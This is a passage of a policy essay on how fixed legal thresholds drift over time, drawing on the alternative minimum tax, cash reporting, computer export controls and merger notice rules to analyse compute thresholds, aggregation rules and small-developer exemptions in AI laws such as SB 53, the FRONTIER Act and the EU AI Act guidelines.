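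Congress later replaced this with a parallel calculation, the alternative minimum tax. Taxpayers work out their ordinary tax, then add back certain deductions, subtract an exemption, apply separate rates, and pay whichever result is higher. In 1993 Congress set the exemption at $45,000 for a married couple and left it unindexed, although it had been indexing the ordinary tax brackets since 1985. For a given real income, the ordinary tax therefore stayed roughly level while the minimum tax gradually rose. Tax cuts in 2001 lowered the ordinary tax further. Because the deductions added back included state taxes and allowances for children, the tax came to fall on large families in high-tax states, who had little in common with Barr's 155.

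From 2001, Congress kept most of these families out of the alternative minimum tax by temporarily raising the exemption, nearly every year by the end. The increase for 2007 became law on December 26 of that year, so late that the IRS had to hold some returns until February while it reprogrammed its computers. Congress had passed no increase for 2012 by the end of that year, so about 30 million people owed the tax under the law as it stood. On January 2, 2013, President Obama signed a permanent fix that set the exemption for couples at $78,750 for 2012 and indexed it to inflation from then on.

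The repair took so long partly because of how Congress estimates the cost of tax changes. Official budget forecasts are based on the law as written, so they included the revenue from those millions of families. Indexing the exemption therefore appeared as a tax cut of about $1.8 trillion over ten years, although hardly anybody in Congress had meant to collect the money. A compute rule raises no comparable revenue, so this obstacle should be smaller.

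Indexing a threshold late also does not remove the people it has already come to cover. After the exemption for the US alternative minimum tax was indexed in 2013, the number of people paying the tax stayed at roughly 4 or 5 million, hundreds of times the original figure, until a 2017 law raised the exemption and cut the number to about 200,000. A legislature that adds an adjustment clause to an old compute rule would likewise have to reset the threshold first.

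### The $10,000 cash report

American banks must report any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. The Treasury chose the figure in 1972 and has never changed it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to $72,880 in 2023. If the threshold had followed inflation, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Inflation may not explain the whole rise in reports, since software has also made banks better at spotting reportable transactions, but the move from cash to cards may have held the number down.

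In 2023, investigators opened fewer than 3% of the reports from the previous ten years. The Treasury's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or $71 million a year in total, but some banks told GAO they spend between $10 and $81 on each.

Yet an estimated 76% of the law enforcement agencies with access to the reports thought that a higher threshold would hurt their work. Their concern is reasonable. Agencies open a larger share of the reports on big sums, but they open more reports of $20,000 or less in total because so many are filed. A threshold of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023, including some that an investigator would have used. Because the threshold was not indexed, the police have a large archive of reports that they would now miss. People who use reports filed under a compute rule could likewise come to oppose raising its threshold.

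Congress ordered the Treasury to review the threshold in a law that took effect in January 2021, with a report due a year later. In May 2026, Anthony (2026) told Congress the threshold was still $10,000. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to congress.wiki's *STREAMLINE Act*. BillTrack50 (2025) lists a House bill that would also raise it to $30,000 and was in committee in January 2026. Adjusted for inflation, a $30,000 threshold would still be less than half its 1972 value.

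### Drift by design, and drift that widens a permission

When Social Security needed money in 1983, Congress made up to half of benefits taxable for pensioners with incomes above the limits in the table. In 1993 it added a second, higher pair of limits, above which up to 85% of benefits are taxable. It indexed neither pair. Adjusted for inflation, a limit of $25,000 in 1984 would have been about $75,000 in 2024.

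This drift looks more deliberate than accidental. Revenue from the tax goes into the trust funds that pay for Social Security and Medicare, and official projections of their finances assume that this revenue will grow. In 2025 Congress gave older taxpayers a temporary extra deduction but left the limits unchanged. A missing adjustment clause therefore doesn't prove that a sponsor forgot to include one. Someone judging a draft compute rule could ask whether its sponsors want it to cover more developers each year.

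The accredited-investor test drifted the other way, giving more people a permission. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets companies sell shares to wealthy people without the disclosures that protect the general public, on the theory that the wealthy can look after themselves. As incomes and house prices rose, millions more households qualified and so lost that protection. In 2010 Congress stopped people from counting their homes toward the $1 million wealth threshold and told the SEC to review the test every four years. But the dollar figures for income and wealth are still those of the 1980s, and people who qualify under them seldom campaign to have them raised.

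Compute rules also contain exemptions. Suppose a law exempted every training run that cost less than $10 million. As computing got cheaper, that exemption would cover larger and larger runs, and the law would stop applying to some of the developers it was written for.

### Export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the American export controls of the 1990s. The Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer faster than a set number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), to keep powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes. MTOPS measure a machine's speed, whereas a training threshold counts the total operations in a training run. But both use computation as a proxy for danger, and improvements in hardware affect both.

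The second table shows the licence threshold from 1992 onward, using figures from the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996 the threshold applied to about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, with a lower threshold for military buyers until 2000.

| Year announced | Licence threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous figure |
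|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

Presidents raised the threshold seven times, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the same count. Together the increases came to almost a thousandfold. The threshold doubled about once a year on average, but it did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half.

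In November 1997, during the long pause, Congress responded to reports that American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons centre and a Chinese military institute. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the same fifty or so countries, and gave officials ten days to object. The president could raise this threshold, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days.

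Two years later, ordinary computers had reached the notice threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) gives ratings of 2,469 MTOPS for a single Motorola G4 chip and 2,130 for an AMD Athlon, so an exporter selling a desktop computer with either chip to a civilian buyer in Moscow had to notify the government first. A server with eight Pentium processors was rated at 8,983, above the civilian licence threshold of 7,000 that had applied until that July. President Clinton announced that month that the notice threshold would rise to 6,500, but the waiting period delayed the change until early 2000. By 2001 most new desktop computers ran at between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003).

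Most of the resulting paperwork concerned harmless sales. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 fast computers for export to these countries, and only 141 of them needed a licence, which indicated a possible military connection. The 1997 law also required officials to check on exported machines abroad. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks, some of them on computers no longer fast enough to need control. The unindexed threshold contributed to the backlog, but so did the Chinese government's control over when American officials could visit.

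#### The waiting period

Clinton announced another increase in February 2000, and the new notice threshold took effect on August 14. Representative Ellen Tauscher complained in the House that May that technology that was modern in February might not be in August. Ike Skelton pointed out that computing power at a given price doubled every 18 months, so the six-month wait took up a third of that time. Both speeches are in the Congressional Record's *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (2000). Congress cut the wait to 60 days that October. Zoe Lofgren had wanted 30 days, the period that applied to tanks and missiles.

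The delay in the FRONTIER Act is as long as the original wait, and training runs grow much faster than computer speeds did in 2000.

The longer wait did have the advantage of giving GAO time to review a change before it took effect. After the president announced the changes of July 1999, GAO published its review in November, while the notice threshold was still at 2,000 and Congress could have acted on the review. Congress let the increase go ahead. Under the shorter wait, the president justified the 190,000 threshold in a report dated December 28, 2001, and it took effect on March 5, 2002, before GAO published its criticism in August.

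The president's report said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at about 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not carried out its standard study of what foreign buyers could get elsewhere, because the computer industry "had made its case informally". The report also did not properly address the other two subjects that the 1997 law required, the machines' military uses and the effect on national security.

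Computers between the old and new thresholds had important military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's military needs. A study by the government's nuclear weapons agency had found that a computer with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. Defense officials told GAO that the new threshold was based on the market and on what they thought they could still control, not on the needs of weapons designers.

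The licensing burden was small, so there was little urgency to give up control over machines with military uses. In 2001 exporters filed only 16 licence applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the department approved 15.

The State Department accepted some of these criticisms but thought the control had already failed, because foreign buyers could link many cheap computers together. The Defense Department disagreed in an October 2001 analysis, which found that such clusters didn't match a purpose-built machine. By 2006 the State Department's view looked stronger, since the Commerce Department could point to Chinese clusters of ordinary computers on the list of the world's 500 fastest.

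This argument for raising the threshold applies only partly to AI compute rules. An American export licence can't keep a fast computer from a Chinese laboratory that can build its own, but a duty to test a model still binds a developer in California no matter how many others can afford the same training run. Cheaper computing is still a reason to exempt harmless developers, but it doesn't make a domestic rule unenforceable in the same way.

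#### The wrong unit

Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS, the unit it was measured in. In 1995, a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark. The formula counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed well, which could overstate a machine's power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also treated a collection of ordinary processors much like a vector supercomputer, a specialised machine built to apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once.

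The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control arm, replaced the old formula in April 2006, eleven years after the Stanford study. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a machine's speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors and by 0.3 if it doesn't, and sets the threshold at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. An ordinary cluster could therefore reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, but a vector machine could reach only about 0.83 trillion. Executive Order 14110 later took a similar approach to AI, giving biological models a lower threshold.

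Even this change was weakly justified. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) reports that the government had licensed 29 computers under extensive conditions since 2002, and that the new threshold removed the licence requirement for 28 of them. The president's report to Congress didn't discuss them.

While converting the regulations to the new unit, officials also found forgotten thresholds. One secondary provision still used 500 MTOPS, which the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted had been "repeatedly overlooked" as the main threshold rose. Another, in the controls on countries that support terrorism, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. Officials kept that one and converted it. A compute rule can keep secondary thresholds from being overlooked by stating the threshold once and having every other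 clause refer to it.

The new threshold also needed to be raised. The states that coordinate these controls agreed on an increase in December 2009, and the president reported to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

Presidents with the power to raise a threshold used it often, even when they had to observe a waiting period. But computer makers had sales at stake and lobbied hard, and a letter from their coalition started the process that led to the 190,000 figure. A hospital or university department caught by a compute rule in 2034 would have much less influence, and might not know that a review was under way.

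Promising regular reviews was not enough either. *High Performance Computers*, the Commerce Department's account of its policy in 2001, reports that the administration committed to reviewing the levels every six months so that mass-market machines would stay free of control. But after January 2002 the licence threshold did not change for four years.

### The merger threshold, and why inflation is the wrong index

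Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and wait before completing it. Congress set the basic threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for more than two decades. By fiscal 2000, companies were reporting nearly 5,000 mergers a year. In December 2000, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005, in line with gross national product. Reported mergers fell to about 1,200 in fiscal 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended. The yearly adjustments brought the threshold to $126.4 million in 2025 without another vote on the amount.

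Each January the commission does a short calculation and publishes the new threshold. Agencies seem to manage this kind of task well. According to GAO (2025), all 49 agencies required by federal law to adjust their fines for inflation did so in 2024. But indexing also preserves the real value of a threshold that Congress set too high. After the initial jump from $15 million to $50 million, the only two hospitals in a small town could merge for $30 million without telling anyone in advance, though their patients might well have paid more afterwards.

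A drafter could copy this clause into a compute rule almost word for word, but would need a different index. With inflation at 3% a year, an indexed threshold of 10^26 operations would reach about 1.09 × 10^26 after three years, while training runs that grow fivefold a year would be 125 times larger. The $10,000 cash threshold took 51 years to fall to about a seventh of its original value. At fivefold annual growth, a fixed compute threshold would fall that far relative to the largest training runs in about fifteen months.

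The merger clause works because gross national product roughly tracks the size of companies and their deals. The revenue conditions in a compute rule could be indexed to inflation or gross national product just as well, since they are amounts of money. But the compute figure needs an index that tracks computing, such as the price of an operation or, for a threshold set relative to the frontier, the size of the largest training run.

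### Were these cases picked because they failed?

The alternative minimum tax and the currency transaction report are well known largely because their fixed thresholds came to cover far more people than they did at first. Newspapers rarely write about a fixed threshold that Congress updated after six years, or one that still covers about the same people as it did in 1980. A drafter therefore can't use a list of notorious cases to judge how often fixed thresholds go wrong.

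Thresholds that are not indexed clearly can drift. A drafter would also like to know how often legislatures correct the number in time, but these cases differ too much to suggest a rate. Presidents raised the computer threshold seven times in a decade, Congress adjusted the minimum tax almost every year, and the Treasury has not changed the cash threshold since 1972.

A fair sample would include thresholds whether or not they led to a scandal. A researcher could list every numerical threshold in, say, the federal statutes and major regulations of 1970 to 1985 before looking at what became of any of them. For each one, the researcher would record whether it had an adjustment clause, how many people it covered at five-year intervals, every change to the number, and whether the law was repealed. The list should include thresholds that grant permissions as well as those that impose duties, and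 thresholds that became too high as well as those that became too low. The coverage figures would be hard to get, since even for the cash reports GAO could not get comparable data from before 2014.

Comparing indexed with unindexed thresholds in such a sample would still mislead, because legislatures don't choose at random which ones to index. Congress probably indexes a threshold when it wants a law to stay narrow, and may leave it fixed when, as with Social Security, it is content for the law to spread. It is more useful to compare a single law before and after it was indexed. The minimum tax went from needing emergency fixes every year to having a stable number of payers, and the merger threshold has not needed another fix since 2000. Both indexes only had to keep up with growth of a few per cent a year. Of these cases, only the computer export controls covered a quantity that came close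 to multiplying within a year, and their threshold never had an automatic index.

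## Counting compute and closing loopholes without widening the rule

A developer can avoid even a well-chosen threshold if the law doesn't specify which operations to add up. Suppose a statute covers any training run above 10^26 operations, with no rule for combining runs. A company planning to use 1.5 × 10^26 could stop at 8 × 10^25, save the model, and call the remaining 7 × 10^25 a second run. It could also have a subsidiary do the remaining training. The finished model would be the same, but the law would no longer apply to it.

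Aggregation rules prevent this by adding separate amounts of compute before comparing the total with the threshold. But they can count compute against people who didn't use it.

Some ways around a threshold are subtler than splitting a run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an existing smaller model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute to run the model. A training total can capture the first three if it includes the compute that went into the borrowed parts, but it can't capture the fourth. The paper found no existing regime that imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

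### Whose operations count

California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same words for staged training. Both count the compute from the original run together with that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other major change. The FRONTIER Act's text before the U.S. House of Representatives describes these as changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The company that stopped at 8 × 10^25 operations and started again would have to add the compute from both runs.

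But the preceding model may be someone else's. Anyone can download an open model, and if its original run took more than 10^26 operations, every modified copy also has a total above 10^26, even if the changes were small. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, counted changes that the developer of a model "applies to such model", which better describes a company building on its own work. The draft also excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less, but the FRONTIER Act dropped that revenue floor from its lowest tier.

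Whether someone who modifies an open model has any duties depends on a second definition, that of a frontier developer. SB 53 describes a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. This most naturally means the person's own computing, although the threshold clause it refers to also counts the original training run.

The FRONTIER Act leaves out the words about what the person used. Its frontier developer has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the other definition. A start-up could argue that it must have used that quantity itself. The regulator could reply that the specifications count the original run, whoever paid for it. Adding a minimum for the developer's own computing would settle the matter. (The clause also refers to "subsection (l)" of a section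 whose definitions have numbers, presumably meaning the twelfth.)

### A start-up and an open model

A start-up might use 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model that was trained with 2 × 10^26, perhaps to answer questions about building codes. At the early-2024 price used in the first section, this would cost about $520,000. A much richer company might use 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model, which would cost about $470 million at that price.

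| Counting rule | Amount that triggers duties | Start-up (10^23) | Richer company (9 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited compute counts | 10^26 in total | Covered | Covered |
| Only own compute counts | 10^26 of its own | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU one-third rule | 6.7 × 10^25 of its own | Not covered | Covered |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning clause | 3 × 10^25 of its own, costing over $10 million | Not covered | Covered |
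| EU consultation draft of 2025 | About 3 × 10^21 of its own | Covered | Covered |

If inherited compute counts, the start-up's model has a total compute of 2.001 × 10^26 and the start-up must comply, although it contributed only one part in two thousand. A hobbyist who trains the model for an afternoon must comply too. If only its own compute counts, the start-up is at a thousandth of the threshold. Under the one-third rule, it would have to use 667 times as much compute before it took on any duties.

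Counting only a company's own compute creates the opposite problem by making the rule too narrow. The richer company has modified a frontier model using nearly as much compute as the American threshold, yet it has no obligations to the regulator.

### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on a provider's legal duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

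The guidelines don't bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, but the European Commission will base its enforcement on them. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* still gave the one-third figure as the current test. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes that figure as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of new data. A fixed threshold would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. Even under the systemic-risk figure, the start-up in the example would have used less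 than a thirtieth of the threshold.

For most models, a modifier that crosses the threshold becomes a provider but has to document only its own changes and the data it added, not the whole model. But if the original model had systemic risk, so does the modified one, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't be expected to foresee what such a large modification will do.

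The consultation draft was much harsher. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, it set the threshold for modifiers at around 3 × 10^21 operations, which the start-up would have exceeded thirtyfold, making it a provider. The same threshold would have applied to developers changing their own models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, so a modest round of fine-tuning could have left a laboratory with a legally distinct model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the final version applies the test only to outsiders. Any later changes that the original provider makes, or pays a contractor to make, count as part of the same model.

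Because the test is a fraction, it allows a lot of compute when the original model is very large. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^26, so an outsider could use thirty times the EU's systemic-risk threshold without meeting the indicative test. Setting the test at one third of the original compute or 10^25 operations, whichever is lower, would fix this.

The test can also leave a model above the systemic-risk threshold without giving either company that trained it an automatic duty to notify the Commission. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and an unrelated firm adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, exceeds the threshold, but the first firm stopped below it and the second added less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, or designate the model because of its capabilities.

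The one-third threshold is strict for small models. A third of 10^23 operations would have cost about $170,000 in early 2024. If prices fell by 30% a year, it would cost about $29,000 five years later. The Commission expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute, and says it may change its approach.

### Fixed amounts and distilled models

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. Under the final text, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues quote in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the modified copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer would have kept some responsibility for it. This would have spared start-ups that fine-tuned below the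 threshold, but it gave developers a reason not to release open models, since they would have had to take reasonable care against harm from strangers' versions.

Distillation is harder to include in a compute total, because most of the compute went into training a separate, larger model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. At early-2024 prices, $5 million bought about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the main threshold. The 2026 amendments largely adopted California's definitions, which don't mention distillation.

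New York's original wording usefully limited distillation to training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, to get similar or equivalent capabilities. A hospital that spent $6 million teaching a model to summarise medical notes, using examples written by a frontier model, could argue that the definition didn't apply because its model did nothing else well. Without the capability requirement, the clause could cover almost anyone who trained a substantial model on internet text, since much of that text now comes from large models. Even with it, the hospital would need to know how much compute went into the larger model, which the developer may keep secret.

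When a developer distills a larger model into a smaller one, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, including the larger model's answers, toward the smaller model's total, but not the compute used to train the larger model. This protects small developers but leaves open the loophole that New York tried to close.

### Affiliates, clusters and cloud accounts

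The FRONTIER Act combines a developer's revenue and AI spending with those of its affiliates, but does not combine their compute. The combined figures for the previous 36 months determine which developers face the bill's heavier duties, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. The June draft counted only revenue from the previous calendar year, which a company could have reduced by delaying some contracts until January.

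An affiliate rule of this kind applies only to frontier developers, so by itself it can't catch a company that trained nothing large. It can if the company also inherits the compute used to train a model it builds on. Suppose a games studio with forty employees belongs to one of the largest technology groups and fine-tunes an open model to write dialogue. If the open model's compute counts toward the studio's total, the studio becomes a frontier developer, and its parent's revenue and AI spending then put it in the bill's highest tier.

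The bill's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control each other, or have a common owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that a parent owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. A court might not read the federal clause so literally, but inserting "directly or" would remove the ambiguity.

Defining control too broadly has caused problems for small companies before. When Congress created emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, most applicants could have no more than 500 employees, including those of affiliates. Under the Small Business Administration's rules, a minority investor able to block board decisions could count as controlling a company. Venture capital funds often have such vetoes, so start-ups with twenty employees worried that they would have to count the staff of every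 other company in their fund's portfolio. Congress had waived the affiliation rules for restaurants, hotels and some other businesses, but not for venture-backed companies in general. A compute rule could avoid this problem by defining control as holding a majority of votes or actually directing the training run.

Executive Order 14110 needed a separate rule for counting hardware. Its cluster limit, equal to about 100,000 of the chips in Sastry and colleagues' cost estimate, applied only to machines joined by a fast network in a single data centre. An owner could stay below the limit by dividing its chips between two data centres and training across both. Counting all of an owner's chips together would close that gap, but it would also cover cloud companies that have thousands of small customers and no large training run. A narrower rule would count sites together only when the owner uses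 them for the same run.

Cloud accounts present a similar choice. A developer can split a training run across three cloud companies, so that each sees only a third of it. The companies could find the total by pooling their customer records, but this would share information about everyone who rents chips, nearly all of whom train nothing large. A rule could instead require the developer, who already knows the total, to report it across all its accounts. That works less well if the developer is willing to lie. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing rules rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

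### What happened with split cash deposits

American banks must file a report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. Splitting a deposit between two branches on the same afternoon therefore doesn't avoid the report, but splitting it over a week would. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to divide transactions to avoid the report. Prosecutors call this structuring, and it is a crime even if the money came from a lawful source.

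The offence has always required intent, but the Supreme Court and Congress disagreed about how much. Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a casino to pay part of a gambling debt. When he learned that the casino would have to report the payment, he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the jury hadn't had to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year. To prove intent, prosecutors now only have to show that a person knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

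Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. Her mother had told her that keeping deposits below $10,000 saved the bank paperwork, and she kept hers below that amount for years. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from her account. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government dropped its case for the money in December 2014.

Her case was not unusual. In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, reported that the money was lawful in 91% of a sample of 278 structuring investigations. The money belonged to people such as jewellers, restaurateurs and petrol station owners. The inspector general said one reason was that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", seizures that investigators could settle faster than a case against a drug trafficker.

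The sample covers cases in which the IRS went after property, so we can't use it to estimate how many criminals the law deterred or missed. Some owners of lawful money may also have been hiding income from the tax authorities. But the sample shows that investigators with a broad anti-avoidance law spent much of their effort on people who weren't the law's main target.

In October 2014, IRS investigators announced that they would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone, except in unusual cases that a senior official approved. Congress set a firmer limit in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner split it to conceal another crime. The limit binds only the IRS, and structuring lawful money remains an offence.

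The intent requirement didn't protect Hinders, because she did mean to keep her deposits below $10,000. The 2019 limit would have protected her, because it requires a crime beyond the splitting itself. A compute rule could similarly depend on whether the separate parts produced a model that the rule would have covered if one company had trained it in a single run.

### Drafting a narrower rule

Drafters can combine several remedies. The sample wordings below are illustrations, and each leaves some way around the rule.

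| Remedy | Sample wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent requirement | "No person shall divide a training run in order to avoid a duty under this Act." | Splits for which the developer can show a business reason |
| Minimum own contribution | "A developer that contributed less than one tenth of the threshold has no duties for the model." | Several independent companies that each stay below the minimum |
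| Safe harbour | "A modifier may rely in good faith on the original developer's published compute figure." | Original developers that understate the figure |
| List of countable operations | "Count pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private training data." | Work moved into categories the list omits |
| Narrow anti-avoidance clause | "Count together all training of one model by or on behalf of companies under common control." | Partners who cooperate without common control |

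A developer's intent should affect the penalty for breaking the rule, not whether the rule applies. Developers need to know before a run starts whether they have to report it, so the answer can't depend on a later investigation of their motives. Considering intent at the penalty stage still lets a regulator treat a company that miscounted its compute differently from one that hid half its run.

The minimum for a developer's own contribution does the most to protect people who trained nothing large. It should apply alongside the model's total, so that a developer has duties only if the total passes 10^26 and its own share passes 10^25. The start-up would then be exempt, while the company that added 9 × 10^25 would have to comply. Affiliates' shares would count together, so a parent couldn't avoid the rule by dividing the work among subsidiaries. If the minimum is defined as a tenth of the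 threshold, it will adjust automatically when the threshold changes.

This minimum would exempt some dangerous modifications. The researchers who removed Llama 2 Chat's safety features for $200, for example, would be far below it. But counting inherited compute would be a poor way to cover such cases, because it would impose the same duties on everyone else who fine-tuned the model. A legislature worried about the removal of safeguards could prohibit that directly.

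A safe harbour is most useful when the modifier lacks information. The Commission's substitute figures serve this purpose in Europe, since a modifier who can't find out the original model's compute can use them instead. The protection should end once the modifier learns that the published figure is wrong.

The European Commission has also written the most detailed list of which operations count. Developers must include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they discard, so a developer that generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten counts all 100. They must also include the compute used to train any existing weights that they start from or merge into the model. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. Leaving out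 safety testing is sensible because a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to do less of it.

Such a list needs updating, since developers can move work into whatever it omits. The Commission put its list in guidelines, which it can amend without new legislation. The Commission also allows estimates a 30% margin of error, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold. A regulator could ask for a recount whenever an estimate comes within 30% of the threshold.

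An anti-avoidance clause should apply to developers who split one model's training to avoid the threshold, not to those who train models below it. A depositor who splits $15,000 into two deposits still has $15,000 in the bank, but a developer who stops at 9 × 10^25 operations has a smaller model than it could have trained. The legislature has already decided not to cover models of that size, and treating a series of them as suspicious would repeat the mistake of the structuring cases.

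The clause should also have a modest consequence. If a regulator finds that two subsidiaries trained one model in turns, it can add their compute together and require the report they should have filed. It can reserve fines for cases where it proves they meant to hide the total. Companies without a common owner could still pass a model between them, each using less compute than the minimum. A drafter could extend the clause to companies that agree in advance to train one model together, without covering strangers who download the same open model.

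## Exempting small developers by revenue, spending and tier

Counting compute carefully doesn't exempt a small company that did train a large model. If prices fall by 30% a year, a run of 10^26 operations will cost about $88 million in early 2029, which many medium-sized companies could pay. Most drafters therefore add an entity test, a condition on the company itself, such as its revenue or its spending on AI. With a revenue threshold of $500 million, for example, a smaller company would stay exempt even if cheaper computing let it train a model above the compute threshold.

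Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has likewise argued that federal transparency rules should apply only to established frontier developers, to avoid burdening start-ups.

### What the tests measure

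| Rule | Condition on the company | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as amended | More than $500 million in revenue | One year |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | 36 months |
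| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million in revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development | One year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | More than $1 billion spent on research and development of general-purpose AI | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |

New York's legislature first passed a spending test, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The 2026 amendments replaced it with California's revenue figure. Utah's failed bill also reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast.

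The FRONTIER Act's figures are three-year totals, so a company meets the $50 million revenue condition if it averages just under $17 million a year. These figures come from the July bill. Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A revenue test protects start-ups, but not organizations that are far from the frontier and earn large revenues from other business. The hypothetical university hospital that spends $15 million on a model in 2034 may well take in more than $500 million a year from patients and insurers. If its model were general enough to count as a frontier model, the hospital would have the same duties in California as the largest AI companies, as would a supermarket chain in the same position. A spending test would exempt both, and so would a test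 like Anthropic's that counts only revenue from AI.

Revenue from AI is harder to measure, though. A company that adds an AI assistant to its accounting software and raises the subscription price by 10% could attribute a tenth of its sales to AI, or all of them, or none.

Spending has the same problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can leave much of their work uncounted if the rules cover only the final training run and ignore repeated computations and abandoned branches. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this by counting everything paid for AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation. But that definition isn't limited to general-purpose AI, so a retailer's spending on software that recommends shoes counts too. It also gives developers a small reason to do less safety work. A company that had spent $990 million over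 three years would enter the large tier by spending another $15 million on security and testing.

### Two companies, and the difference between "and" and "or"

Suppose two companies have each trained a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations. One is a research lab with rich investors and almost no products. Over three years, it has earned $40 million and spent $3.6 billion on AI, or $1.2 billion a year. The other is a software company that earns $600 million and spends $100 million on AI each year, or $1.8 billion and $300 million over three years.

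| Test | Research lab | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: revenue above $500 million | Below | Above |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Below, for lack of revenue | Below, for lack of spending |
| The same tier with "or" instead of "and" | Above | Above |
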